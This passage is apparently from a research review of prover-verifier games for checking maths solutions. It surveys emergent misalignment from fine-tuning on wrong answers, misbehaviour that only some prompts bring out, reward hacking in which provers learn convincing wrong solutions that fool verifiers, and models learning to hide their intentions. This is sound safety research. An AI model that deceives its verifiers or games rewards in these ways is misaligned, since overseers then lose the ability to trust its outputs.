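To explain the pattern, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity down into many features, a lot of which correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. On this account, training on wrong answers makes the model behave more like a kind of person it learned to imitate from its original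 training text. Such a character, for instance a "bad boy persona", even appeared in the reasoning of some models trained on inaccurate answers. If this is right, a sneaky prover's risk of misalignment depends on whether its training looks more like the work of a malicious character or of a teacher setting exercises.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, compared with at most 0.42% for good answers in the same fields. They also fine-tuned on web documents that strongly activated the features, such as stories about villains. These human-written documents did not reliably produce misalignment, but questions and answers that a model wrote from the same content did.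 A sneaky prover's solutions are also model-written answers to questions, so they have the form that seems to cause misalignment.

### Does it matter whether the model could have got it right?

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest in content to the game. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) had observed, in their work on persona vectors (directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits), that fine-tuning a model on invalid solutions to maths problems made it more inclined to "evil" behaviour. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspected that the size of this effect depends on how strongly the model's own knowledge contradicts the answers it trains on.

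Like Kirchner and colleagues, they took their maths problems from the grade-school collection published by Cobbe and colleagues. They prompted a model to make an error in one step of each solution and carry it through consistently, then asked it three times to make the solution more wrong. GPT-4.1-mini rated every version from 1 to 10 for wrongness, and they sorted the versions into five levels. In one example the correct answer was 108. The solution from the mildest level was correct until the last multiplication and gave 110, while the one from the worst level misread two quantities, multiplied by the wrong number and gave 240. Before training, they deleted the instruction to be wrong, so the fine-tuned model, Qwen3.6-27B, saw only problems and wrong solutions.

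The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to more than 60% after training on the worst. The trend was the same for trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, and the models lost little general ability.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured how much the original model believed each wrong answer by giving it a multiple-choice version of the question and recording the probability it put on that answer. The less the model believed the answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them. On Betley and colleagues' questions, the correlation was above 0.8 in all four subjects. The fine-tuned models gave wrong answers when they had to write their own, but still preferred the correct option in multiple choice. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

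Wrongness and disbelief rise together in that experiment, so it cannot separate them. A second experiment comes closer to doing so. The researchers chose 12 facts that the model already believed, such as the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum, and taught it a false version of each in two ways. For one dataset, they prompted the model to answer as if the false claim were true and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave it a prompt describing a coherent world in which the claim was true. They again removed the prompts before training.

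The first dataset produced more misalignment than the second for all 12 facts on Betley and colleagues' questions, and for 11 of the 12 on another set of questions. Misalignment was highest where the model's internal activity still marked the true fact as true after training. Within the first dataset, the correlation between the two was 0.96, excluding one outlier, a fact about Pluto. This is fairly good evidence that the model's beliefs matter, although the two datasets also differ in wording and 12 facts is a small sample.

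A capable prover in the sneaky role is in much the same position as these models, since it often writes wrong solutions to problems it could solve. In Kim and Lee's version of the game, the sneaky prover even received the correct answer. However, a solution with one small slip, like the better examples from the later rounds of the game, would probably rank near the mild end of the scale, where the misalignment rate was closer to 4% than to 60%.

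This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' findings on subtle errors. They excluded absurd answers, which may explain some of the conflict. Their subtle errors were also mostly bad advice on topics like health, which could harm anyone who followed it, while a small error in a school problem could not. For grade-school maths, *Knowingly Wrong* is the better guide, but it is a single study that used only supervised fine-tuning, so it is not enough to establish that subtle errors are safe.

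A developer also could not rely on screening the data. Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text, flagged at most 2.2% of each false-fact dataset, but about three quarters or more of two datasets of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

### Asking for the wrong answer

Much of the effect goes away if the prompt gives the model a good reason to produce the bad output. In a control for their original experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code the same but changed the users' messages to ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The likely reason is that giving insecure code to a teacher who asks for it is helpful, whereas slipping it into a customer's program is not.

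Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prompt, which presents the flaw as a study aid, does something very similar, though they give no sign of having intended this.

Others have since turned the idea into a general technique, inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, then leaves it out at deployment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic used it in reinforcement learning on models that had learned to cheat at their tasks, and that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude. The reinforcement learning experiment is the most encouraging precedent for the sneaky role, because it also used a prompt that permits the behaviour.

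Harmless data can also reduce misalignment. After insecure code had made a model misaligned, Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment by fine-tuning the model on 200 harmless examples. The prover-verifier game already includes good behaviour, since about half of its prompts reward correct solutions. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, and GPT-4.1 to no more than about 2%.

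Educational framing may not protect every model. Nadaf repeated Betley and colleagues' comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller model than GPT-4o. The model gave misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of cases after training on insecure code, and in 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the same code with the educational framing, which was expected to lower the rate. Nadaf tested only one model, and the rates are low enough that the difference may mean little, but a developer relying on a study-aid prompt would want to check that it works on their own model.

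### Misbehaviour that only some prompts bring out

Dubiński and colleagues make a more serious objection. They confirmed that framing, mixing and later harmless training nearly eliminate misalignment on the standard questions. Then they altered the prompts to resemble the training data. For models trained on insecure code with an educational framing, they presented each question as part of preparing materials for a class. For the others, they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

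| Training | Standard questions | Prompts that resemble training |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, requested for a legitimate purpose (GPT-4.1) | near zero | 7.1% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversation (GPT-4o) | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversation (GPT-4.1) | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations (GPT-4o) | near zero | 0.41% |

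They call this conditional misalignment. When the cue is present, the model shows the same wide range of bad behaviour as before, on topics unrelated to code. One GPT-4.1 model trained with the educational framing looked harmless when asked about gender roles, but with the class-materials wording added, it replied that women belong in the kitchen.

After training with the educational framing, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time, even when prompted with the class-materials wording. Harmless training afterward also worked well in practice. The remaining 0.41% with the cue was about ten times the rate without it, but still small, and most of it came from two of the eight questions. Mixing looks much worse, which is a problem for the prover-verifier game because it uses mixing.

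Dubiński and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles a prover with a role prompt. They told GPT-4.1 to give obviously incorrect answers to trivia questions and be truthful about everything else, then fine-tuned it on its wrong answers with the same instruction in place. Under that exact instruction, 11.6% of the fine-tuned model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, despite the requirement to be truthful outside trivia. Two similar instructions, one asking for "obvious" answers and the other for right answers, produced no misalignment.

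Training a model on its own wrong answers and including reasoning in the training data both bring this set-up closer to reinforcement learning, and both made the problem smaller. Under the exact instruction, GPT-4.1 had a higher rate when it trained on another model's wrong answers (21.6%) than when it trained on its own. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell to 3.1% when it trained on another model's answers together with the reasoning behind them, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning. The reasoning probably helps because it states the innocent explanation, that the user wants a wrong answer. But training on its own answers did not substantially help Qwen3-32B. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning itself.

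It can also be hard to predict what will trigger the behaviour. In one experiment, the fine-tuning data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. At test time, the models almost never claimed to be Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did with the original one. Some also did so often when instructed never to adopt an unexpected character. The results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt produced much narrower triggers.

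The general problem extends to reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues write that the Anthropic researchers also tried ordinary safety training on models that had learned to cheat. The training eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model carried out tasks on its own.

### A prover with two roles

None of these studies trained a prover in both roles and then tested how it behaved outside its task. Kirchner and colleagues trained on a single dataset of school maths and did not examine the effects on the model in other areas. Everything in this subsection is therefore extrapolation.

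Their helpful and sneaky prompts are identical except for one added paragraph that asks for the flaw. The nearest parallel is another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish, in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved normally on the standard questions and scored as well as the original on a truthfulness test. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

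By analogy, a released prover would probably behave well under its usual prompt, and any misalignment would show up in requests that resemble the sneaky prompt. Ordinary users could make such requests, and a teacher might well ask for a worked solution with a mistake for pupils to find.

There are reasons to expect a smaller effect than in the recipe experiment:

- Poisoned food is plainly malicious, while a planted error in a school exercise has an innocent use. Dubiński and colleagues hypothesise that inoculation works better when the behaviour has a weaker association with malice.
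- The prover trains on its own solutions, which helped GPT-4.1 in the trivia experiment.
- The prover returns to its original weights at the start of every round, so the released version has had only one round of sneaky training.

Unlike training on wrong trivia answers, the sneaky role rewards a model for getting an error past a checker. Wang and colleagues saw more deception and sabotage in models that had learned to cheat, which suggests that this reward could matter more than the wrong answers themselves. The standard questions would also be a poor way to detect its effects.

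The game also depends on the model keeping its helpful and sneaky roles separate. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) found that harmful fine-tuning makes it harder for models to keep characters separate. Models from four families answered a questionnaire about morality while playing each of 100 characters, ten times per question. After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme answers. For GPT-4o, the share of ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. Each character also answered the same question less consistently, and the measure of consistency fell by 75% on average across the four families. However, training on secure code lowered it by 60%, so most of the loss seems to come from fine-tuning in general. The paper did not study provers, but if sneaky training had a similar effect, the helpful role might pick up some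 of the sneaky role's behavior.

It might be possible to block the misalignment during training, but this could also stop the model from learning what the training is meant to teach. Nadaf identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to reckless versus careful characters, and removed them throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. In a prover-verifier game, that behaviour is writing convincing wrong answers, so this method might produce a sneaky prover that doesn't write any.

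A direct test would not be difficult. A developer could ask a finished prover the standard questions with no system prompt, with the helpful prompt, with the sneaky prompt, and after a teacher's request for a planted mistake. The test should also include tasks in which the model could deceive an overseer, and it should compare the results with those of a second prover trained against the same verifier but only in the helpful role. Until someone runs this test, it seems reasonable to expect that the risk is low under ordinary prompts. There is too little evidence to quantify the risk under prompts that resemble the sneaky one.

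### Lost accuracy in the helpful role

A more ordinary problem is that the helpful role loses accuracy late in each round, which Kirchner and colleagues tentatively attribute to the weights it shares with the sneaky role. This is plausible, because the sneaky reward makes wrong steps more likely on the same kinds of problem, and only one paragraph of the prompt distinguishes the two roles. But no experiment isolates the cause. Provers trained on the verifier's score alone, with no sneaky role, also lost accuracy eventually, so some of the fall could come from the helpful role learning to exploit the verifier. The SRC reward only partly prevents this, because it doesn't favour correct solutions among those that score at or below average.

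The rule for ending a round makes the problem worse, because the helpful role is already past its best by the time the sneaky role catches up. A developer could keep an earlier version of the prover from the same round. This would have little effect on the verifier, because its training ended before the prover's began.

The late dip is separate from the accuracy gap between the final helpful prover and a model trained only to be correct. The helpful role also has to write solutions that a small verifier finds convincing, and in this set-up the model can reason only in the solution itself. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a readable solution. They add that training pressure on a model's reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions. This concern applies to both the helpful and sneaky roles, so moving the sneaky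 role into a separate model would not remove it.

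## Are the mistakes a model makes on its own enough?

A developer who wants to avoid the sneaky role can get flawed solutions from a language model in three other ways. The simplest is to sample a frozen generator, a model whose weights stay fixed while it supplies data, and keep its natural errors. The developer can also ask a frozen model to write a flawed solution on purpose, or train a model to get high scores from the verifier and collect the errors it makes during training. Natural errors are clearly enough to train a useful verifier, but it is much less clear that they can train one that withstands an adversary. Convincing natural errors also become rarer as models improve.

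### Sampling a frozen generator

Cobbe and colleagues introduced the basic method in 2021. They had 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, or roughly 750,000 solutions to mark.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" deliberately stopped training its generator after two passes through the training problems, because a verifier learns more from varied solutions than from near-copies. The generator's accuracy on a single attempt was still rising at that point, but its attempts were starting to look alike. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts was correct peaked within the first few passes and then fell.

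The verifier also needed many training problems. With a small set, using it worked no better than training the generator for longer, probably because the verifier memorised the right answers instead of learning to recognise sound reasoning.

Many verifiers train on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong, and a frozen generator may also fail to produce such pairs. For their main human study, Kirchner and colleagues drew 128 solutions per problem from each round's helpful prover. For about a third of the problems, the 128 solutions were either all correct or all wrong.

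Saving a model's attempts while it is still learning can add variety. *Critique to Verify* (2025) describes training a solver by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers and recording its solutions throughout. The verifier's data can then include mistakes from every stage of the solver's training. The solver is rewarded for correct answers, so it isn't trained to fool anyone. A small language model then writes a critique of each solution, because labeling a solution "wrong" doesn't explain the mistake.

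### How many samples does a convincing error take?

Suppose a generator is right 95% of the time, and one in 50 of its wrong solutions is convincing enough to fool the current verifier. (These numbers are only illustrative.) The probability that a random sample is a convincing error is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, so finding one takes about 1,000 samples. If a is the generator's accuracy and q is the share of its wrong solutions that are convincing, then

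samples per convincing error = 1 / ((1 − a) · q)

| Generator's accuracy | Samples per convincing error, if q = 1/50 | Samples for 100,000 convincing errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 63 | 6.3 million |
| 95% | 1,000 | 100 million |
| 99% | 5,000 | 500 million |
| 99.9% | 50,000 | 5 billion |

The top row uses the accuracy of the smaller of Cobbe and colleagues' two main models. Errors were easy to collect in 2021, but a model that has nearly mastered grade-school maths makes few of them.

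Training the verifier makes the shortage worse, because q falls as the verifier improves. If q drops from one in 50 to one in 500, the generator with 95% accuracy needs 10,000 samples per convincing error. The formula also applies the same rates to every problem. Such a generator may solve most problems every time and fail repeatedly on a few, so extra samples would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

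On the other hand, stronger models make more convincing errors, so q should be higher for a better generator. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave Olympiad-level problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then had the same three models check the solutions. All three caught errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver.

A developer can also switch to harder problems. On one such set, Claude Sonnet 4 got only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right, so wrong solutions were plentiful, but solutions were hard to label. Most of the problems were open-ended, with no short answer to compare against, and labeling 200 solutions took more than 500 hours of human work.

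### Choosing the errors that the verifier scores highest

If people have to label the solutions, it makes sense to show them the most informative ones. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) does this for a verifier that scores each step of a solution. The generator writes N solutions to each problem, and a program discards those with the right final answer. The current verifier ranks the rest, and people label the steps of only the top K. Each of these solutions has a wrong answer and a high score, so the verifier must be mistaken about at least one step. The researchers then repeat the process with an improved verifier. Choosing high-scoring wrong solutions in this way is often called hard-negative selection.

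Selecting the wrong answers that the verifier scores highest mainly saves labelling. In 100 samples from a generator that is right 95% of the time, about five are wrong. The verifier can rank all five in moments, and a person reads only the top one. But selection does not make convincing errors more common. If q, the share of wrong answers that are convincing, is one in 50, the chance that at least one of the five is convincing is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With 1,000 samples, about 50 are wrong and the chance rises to 64%.

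Cobbe and colleagues suspected that when the verifier had too many solutions to choose from, wrong ones with high scores hurt their results. Hard-negative selection would train the verifier on those wrong solutions. However, it can only choose from what the generator already writes, while reinforcement learning can make a rare type of error common.

Selection also magnifies grading mistakes. Suppose the program that checks final answers wrongly rejects one correct solution in 1,000, perhaps because the model wrote a fraction where the answer key has a decimal. For the 95% generator, that produces 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095 misgraded solutions per sample, almost as many as the 0.001 real convincing errors. A good verifier gives the misgraded solutions high scores because they are correct, so the selection step picks them. Nearly half of the apparent convincing errors would then be correct solutions,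 and training on them would teach the verifier to reject good work. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, people read the selected solutions and could catch these mistakes. A fully automatic version would need a very reliable checker.

Ranking by score alone might also return many examples of one type of mistake. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) describes a verifier that tags each error by type, such as a missing step or misused symbols, which helps it gather a more varied set. The aim was to train the solver to avoid these mistakes, so the results don't show whether the variety would make a verifier more robust.

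### Asking a frozen model for a flawed solution

Getting convincing errors takes far fewer samples if a model is asked for wrong solutions than if it is left to make mistakes on its own. If the model complies with the request nine times in ten, and one in 50 of its wrong solutions is convincing, getting a convincing error takes about 56 samples instead of 1,000.

Researchers already routinely prompt models to write wrong answers, as Hammond and Adam-Day did for buggy programs and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did for incorrect maths solutions. A developer could also use Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prompt without the reinforcement learning. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so writing the errors cannot make it misaligned.

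The quality of deliberate errors is less certain, because a model that has the right answer must invent a mistake and may invent one that no model would make on its own. Pandit and colleagues raise this concern about PRMBench, a benchmark that uses a language model to insert errors into correct solutions, so they used only natural errors in their own benchmark. The concern is reasonable, but they did not measure how much the two kinds of error differ.

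If the correct solutions come from an ordinary prompt, the verifier may also learn to tell them from the wrong ones by surface cues such as style. Using nearly identical prompts for correct and wrong solutions would reduce this risk, but Kirchner and colleagues' two roles still drifted apart in style in the early rounds despite such prompts.

The most important limitation is that a frozen model doesn't adapt to the verifier. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, prompting alone was not enough, and the sneaky role needed fresh training in every round. But their prover had been only lightly fine-tuned on maths text and may not have followed the prompt well. Current chat models would probably do better, especially if the developer asked for many flawed solutions and kept only those with high scores. This would be worth testing before paying to train an adversary.

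### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Marking by final answer also labels some flawed solutions correct. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They collected solutions from 12 open-weight models to problems from four public datasets, and sampled equal numbers with right and wrong final answers. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the earliest error in each solution. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% on which fewer than three experts agreed, which left 3,400.

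They used this set to test verifiers, which must name the earliest wrong step or state that there is none. A verifier's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a verifier that accepts everything scores zero. The table gives the F1 scores of two 7-billion-parameter verifiers. One is Math-Shepherd, whose training steps were labelled by the estimated probability that each leads to the right final answer. Zheng and colleagues trained the other on PRM800K, the human step labels collected for *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

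| Problems | Right answers with an error in the reasoning | F1, labels from final answers | F1, human step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 47.9 | 68.2 |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 29.5 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 24.8 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 51.8% | 23.8 | 44.3 |

For grade-school problems, few enough flawed solutions are labeled correct that the errors can be ignored. For the hardest set, more than half of the solutions that a program would label correct contain an error. A verifier trained on those labels learns to accept bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. These solutions are also some of the most useful flawed examples a developer could have, but they enter the data labeled as correct.

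Zheng and colleagues suspect this is one reason why Math-Shepherd does badly. Another is that its labels depend on the model that wrote the solutions. A strong model may recover from a step that a weak one would not, so the same step can get different labels.

The two verifiers started from different models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Another verifier, Skywork-PRM-7B, came from the same Qwen2.5-Math family as the one with human labels. It did slightly better on grade-school problems, at 70.8, but fell to 21.0 on Omni-MATH. This suggests the training data matters more than the starting model, at least on hard problems.

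*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) supports this with a newer comparison. A verifier trained on pseudo-labels, which stand in for real step labels, had a very low F1 on ProcessBench. The best result came from a verifier trained with large-scale supervision of individual steps.

The opposite mistake, a solution with a wrong final answer but no error that the experts could find, occurred in fewer than 1% of cases. That rate is acceptable for most purposes, but it is still enough to spoil hard-negative selection.

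Better labels can come from software instead of people. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses a second language model to judge each step without a reference answer, but that model will mislabel any error it misses. Lean can label steps exactly if they can be translated into its code. With the same recipe and training budget, the verifiers in *LeanPRM* beat ones trained on PRM800K on four of five benchmarks. This may be because the labels were better or because the training data consisted of proofs, and the experiment could not separate the two explanations. The wrong proofs were all Claude's own mistakes, and *LeanPRM* acknowledges that these may cover a narrower range of errors than a proof verifier should catch.

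### Natural errors from strong models

Pandit and colleagues' benchmark gives a better idea of how verifiers handle natural errors in difficult work. Experts graded all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. They counted a step as wrong if it was insufficiently justified or relied on an earlier mistake, and by this standard 42% of the steps were wrong.

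Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a dedicated step-by-step verifier, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, the highest score for a verifier of its kind. It scored 37.3 on the new benchmark, below the 50 that Pandit and colleagues give for random guessing. Llama-3.3-70B, a general model prompted to check solutions, fell from 58.0 to 2.5. GPT-5 did best on the new benchmark, at 69.7.

The weaker verifiers failed because they accepted almost every step, right or wrong. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that a result held generally but proved it for only one input, and the open-weight verifier Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. None of these errors came from a model trying to deceive anyone, so a verifier that misses them would be easy for a deceptive model to fool.

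These were 2025 models, and newer ones should do better, but Claude Opus 4.8's results in Kong and colleagues' test suggest the problem remains.

Scores may have fallen between the two benchmarks because the new problems are harder, because they are mostly open-ended, or because the solutions come from stronger models. The comparison between the three generators is more informative. Errors from Gemini 2.5 Pro were the hardest to catch, including for Gemini itself. A verifier trained on a weak generator's mistakes therefore gets little practice with the errors it will meet when it checks a strong one. It also seems unwise to rely on a model alone to find its own errors when labelling data.

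### Training a prover on the verifier's score alone

Kirchner and colleagues tested an approach between natural errors and a sneaky prover, which they call iterative Goodharting. The prover has no role and no instruction to be wrong. Its reward for a solution is just the verifier's score:

R = V(x, z)

As long as the verifier generally scores correct solutions higher, this reward pushes the prover to solve problems correctly. Eventually the prover finds wrong solutions that score even higher, and its accuracy collapses. In the made-up scores for the exam problem, the subtle wrong answer of 15 minutes got 4 and the correct answer got 2, so this reward would favour the wrong answer.

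Each round continues until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions are correct, averaged over the last 80 training steps. Kirchner and colleagues then sample equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from every saved version of the prover in that round, using problems reserved for the verifier. This gives them early mistakes as well as late exploits. They mix these solutions into the verifier's training data, keeping the total number of solutions per problem constant, and start the next round.

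The verifier became more robust to this pressure. In later rounds, the prover generally needed more steps before its accuracy collapsed, though this progress sometimes reversed when the verifier had 0.1% of the prover's pretraining compute. Verifiers with 0.3% to 1% of the prover's compute gained the most robustness, while smaller ones and one with as much compute as the prover gained less. Up to 1%, larger verifiers needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer exploit them within 8,000 steps.

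Kirchner and colleagues also tested robustness to other attackers by training new sneaky provers, with both the SRC and CGC rewards, against verifiers of two sizes. Robustness rose between some rounds but not others, but the verifier did get better at picking a correct solution from a balanced set.

They found no significant change over three rounds in how accurately people judged the solutions. This result came from the same flawed pilot study as their human results on sneaky solutions, so it is weak evidence either way. They conclude that the method makes verifiers sounder "to a certain extent".

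One possible reason for the mixed results is that this method also produces too few errors. A sneaky prover earns a positive reward only when it is wrong, so training keeps pushing it toward mistakes that the verifier accepts. A prover rewarded only for its score gets no benefit from being wrong once the verifier is hard to fool, so its solutions may then be mostly correct. Kirchner and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

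Iterative Goodharting also rewards deception. The prover gets more reward for a wrong solution that fools the verifier than for a correct one that the verifier scores lower, and by the end of each round most of its solutions are wrong. This could be worse than the sneaky role in one respect, because the prover learns to write convincing wrong answers without a sneaky prompt to give it an innocent reason. On the other hand, nobody has asked it to deceive, and it may not internally represent its answers as wrong. Either way, developers should not release the prover produced at the end of a round.

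*ScalePRM* tests Intuitor, a method that rewards a model for its own certainty instead of a verifier's score. The reward rose steadily throughout training, but accuracy on three sets of maths problems collapsed after only 150 steps, as the model learned to give confident wrong answers.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeekMath-V2 is the most ambitious recent use of model errors. Its loop is similar to that of iterative Goodharting, but much more effort goes into the labels. Shao and colleagues gathered 17,503 problems from online archives of mathematics contests. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Experts then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one.

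The verifier writes an analysis of a proof and then gives the proof a score s′. Its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score. With this reward alone, the verifier can earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, on further expert judgments, to check whether the issues the verifier lists are real, and multiplied the reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Because the meta-verifier also measured that quality, part of the gain could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly.

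The generator then trains on the verifier's score, with no expert in the loop. It must also assess its own proof, and its reward (if it follows the required format) is

R = 0.76 · (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 · (quality of the self-assessment)

When the verifier gives a proof 0, the generator earns a reward of 0 if it claimed the proof was perfect and 0.24 if it accurately reported that the proof fails. This is a sensible way to encourage honesty about errors the verifier can detect. But a flawed proof that the verifier accepts as perfect can still earn the full reward of 1, just as a correct one can.

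The new proofs become training data for the next verifier, and someone has to label them. At first, experts did this with help from the verifier. For the last two iterations, an automatic procedure replaced them:

1. The verifier analyses each proof n times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a problem m times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
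3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that the proof received, that score becomes its label.
4. If no attempt finds a genuine problem, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is discarded.

Repeated checking helps because one confirmed error is enough to reject a proof. If a verifier catches a particular flaw in only 10% of its attempts, the chance that it catches the flaw at least once in 64 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9%. A majority vote over the same attempts would almost never catch it. This may explain why Pandit and colleagues saw no meaningful benefit from majority votes over up to 16 quick judgments from gpt-oss-20B.

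The attempts are not fully independent, though, since they come from one model. If the verifier never notices a certain kind of flaw, more attempts won't help, and the procedure labels the proof correct. The verifier is then trained to accept the kind of error it most needed to learn to catch. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they don't give a figure, and agreement could be good on average even with a small number of these cases.

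The final model nevertheless did very well. Besides its near-perfect Putnam score, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, and four of six, with partial credit on a fifth, at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematical experts checked these proofs. If the loop had taught the generator to exploit the verifier, the experts would have rejected its proofs, so the results are good evidence that the generator improved. They are weaker evidence that the verifier is sound, because Shao and colleagues did not freeze the verifier and train a new adversary to fool it.

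## Can convincing errors be made by rule?

A program can insert errors into correct solutions as fast as a developer needs and record where each one is. Natural errors become rare as models improve, and experts have to label them when the problems are hard. However, rule-made errors differ from the ones models make. Detectors that do very well on inserted errors have repeatedly done badly on real ones, and better rules alone have not closed the gap.

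### The procedure

A correct solution to the problem about John's exams has four steps: 2 × 45 = 90, 45 + 90 = 135, 3 × 60 = 180, and 180 − 135 = 45. A program could corrupt it like this:

1. Choose a step, here the second.
2. Apply an error of a known type. A one-digit slip turns 135 into 125.
3. Recompute every later step from the wrong value, so the last line becomes 180 − 125 = 55.
4. Check that the result is really wrong. The correct answer is 45, so the program keeps this solution.

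If the program skipped the third step, the solution would give the sum as 125 and then subtract 135. A verifier could reject it without doing any arithmetic, because the two numbers disagree. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, corrupted school maths in this simpler way, shifting, doubling or halving numbers until half of the statements were wrong. In one example, about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs, 10 eggs remain after baking, 9 are left to sell, each costs $1, and the total is $18. Few models trying to answer correctly would write that.

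The fourth step is necessary because a rule can fail to produce an error. For example, a program that swapped the two numbers in 45 + 90 would leave the sum unchanged. Comparing final answers catches this case, but would also discard solutions that reach the right answer through a bad step. To keep those, the program has to check the step itself.

### Proving that a step is wrong

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, make convincing errors by rule for problems in formal logic. A process reward model is a verifier that scores each step of a solution, so its training data should show where the reasoning first goes wrong.

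In their set-up, a solution is a chain of steps s₁, …, s_T, and each step has supporting facts, a rule and a conclusion. A step is prefix-valid if its conclusion follows from the starting facts and the steps before it. For every correct chain C⁺, they build a corrupted chain C⁻ that is identical before step k. Step k of C⁻ is the first error because it is not prefix-valid, and the later steps follow from the corrupted state.

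One method builds a correct chain of reasoning backwards from its conclusion, using a pool of rule templates. A symbolic prover, a program that determines whether a conclusion follows from given premises, checks each step. The method then corrupts an intermediate step. The rule used at that step limits which errors are possible, so the error fits the inference it replaces.

One of their chains is about a character called London, who studies whale songs. Its last rule is that London either grew up by the sea or learned to navigate by sound, but not both. Earlier steps established that the first is false, so the second must be true. The corrupted step applies the rule as if both had to be true or both false, and concludes that London never learned to navigate by sound.

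The final training set has 20,000 examples, with 11 types of error.

| Kind | Share | What goes wrong in the step |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 18.1% | Reads "exactly one of A and B" as "both or neither" |
| Local | 18.0% | Reads "exactly one of A and B" as "at least one" |
| Local | 18.0% | Confuses "A and B" with "A or B" |
| Local | 9.7% | Ignores a necessary condition |
| Local | 7.3% | Allows A to be true and B false despite "if A then B" |
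| Local | 4.6% | Evaluates only part of a compound condition |
| Local | 2.9% | Changes the value of B because A is false, which "if A then B" does not justify |
| Structural | 6.5% | Infers A from B, using "if A then B" backwards |
| Structural | 5.9% | Repeats a conclusion that the chain has already established |
| Structural | 4.7% | Relies on a step that relies on it in turn |
| Structural | 4.3% | Uses a fact that no earlier step has established |

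For local errors, the prover tries to derive the corrupted conclusion from the original earlier steps, and Chi and Wang discard the example if the prover succeeds. This test does not suit structural errors, because their conclusions may well be true. For these, they check that the step uses a rule in the wrong direction, violates the order of dependencies or is circular.

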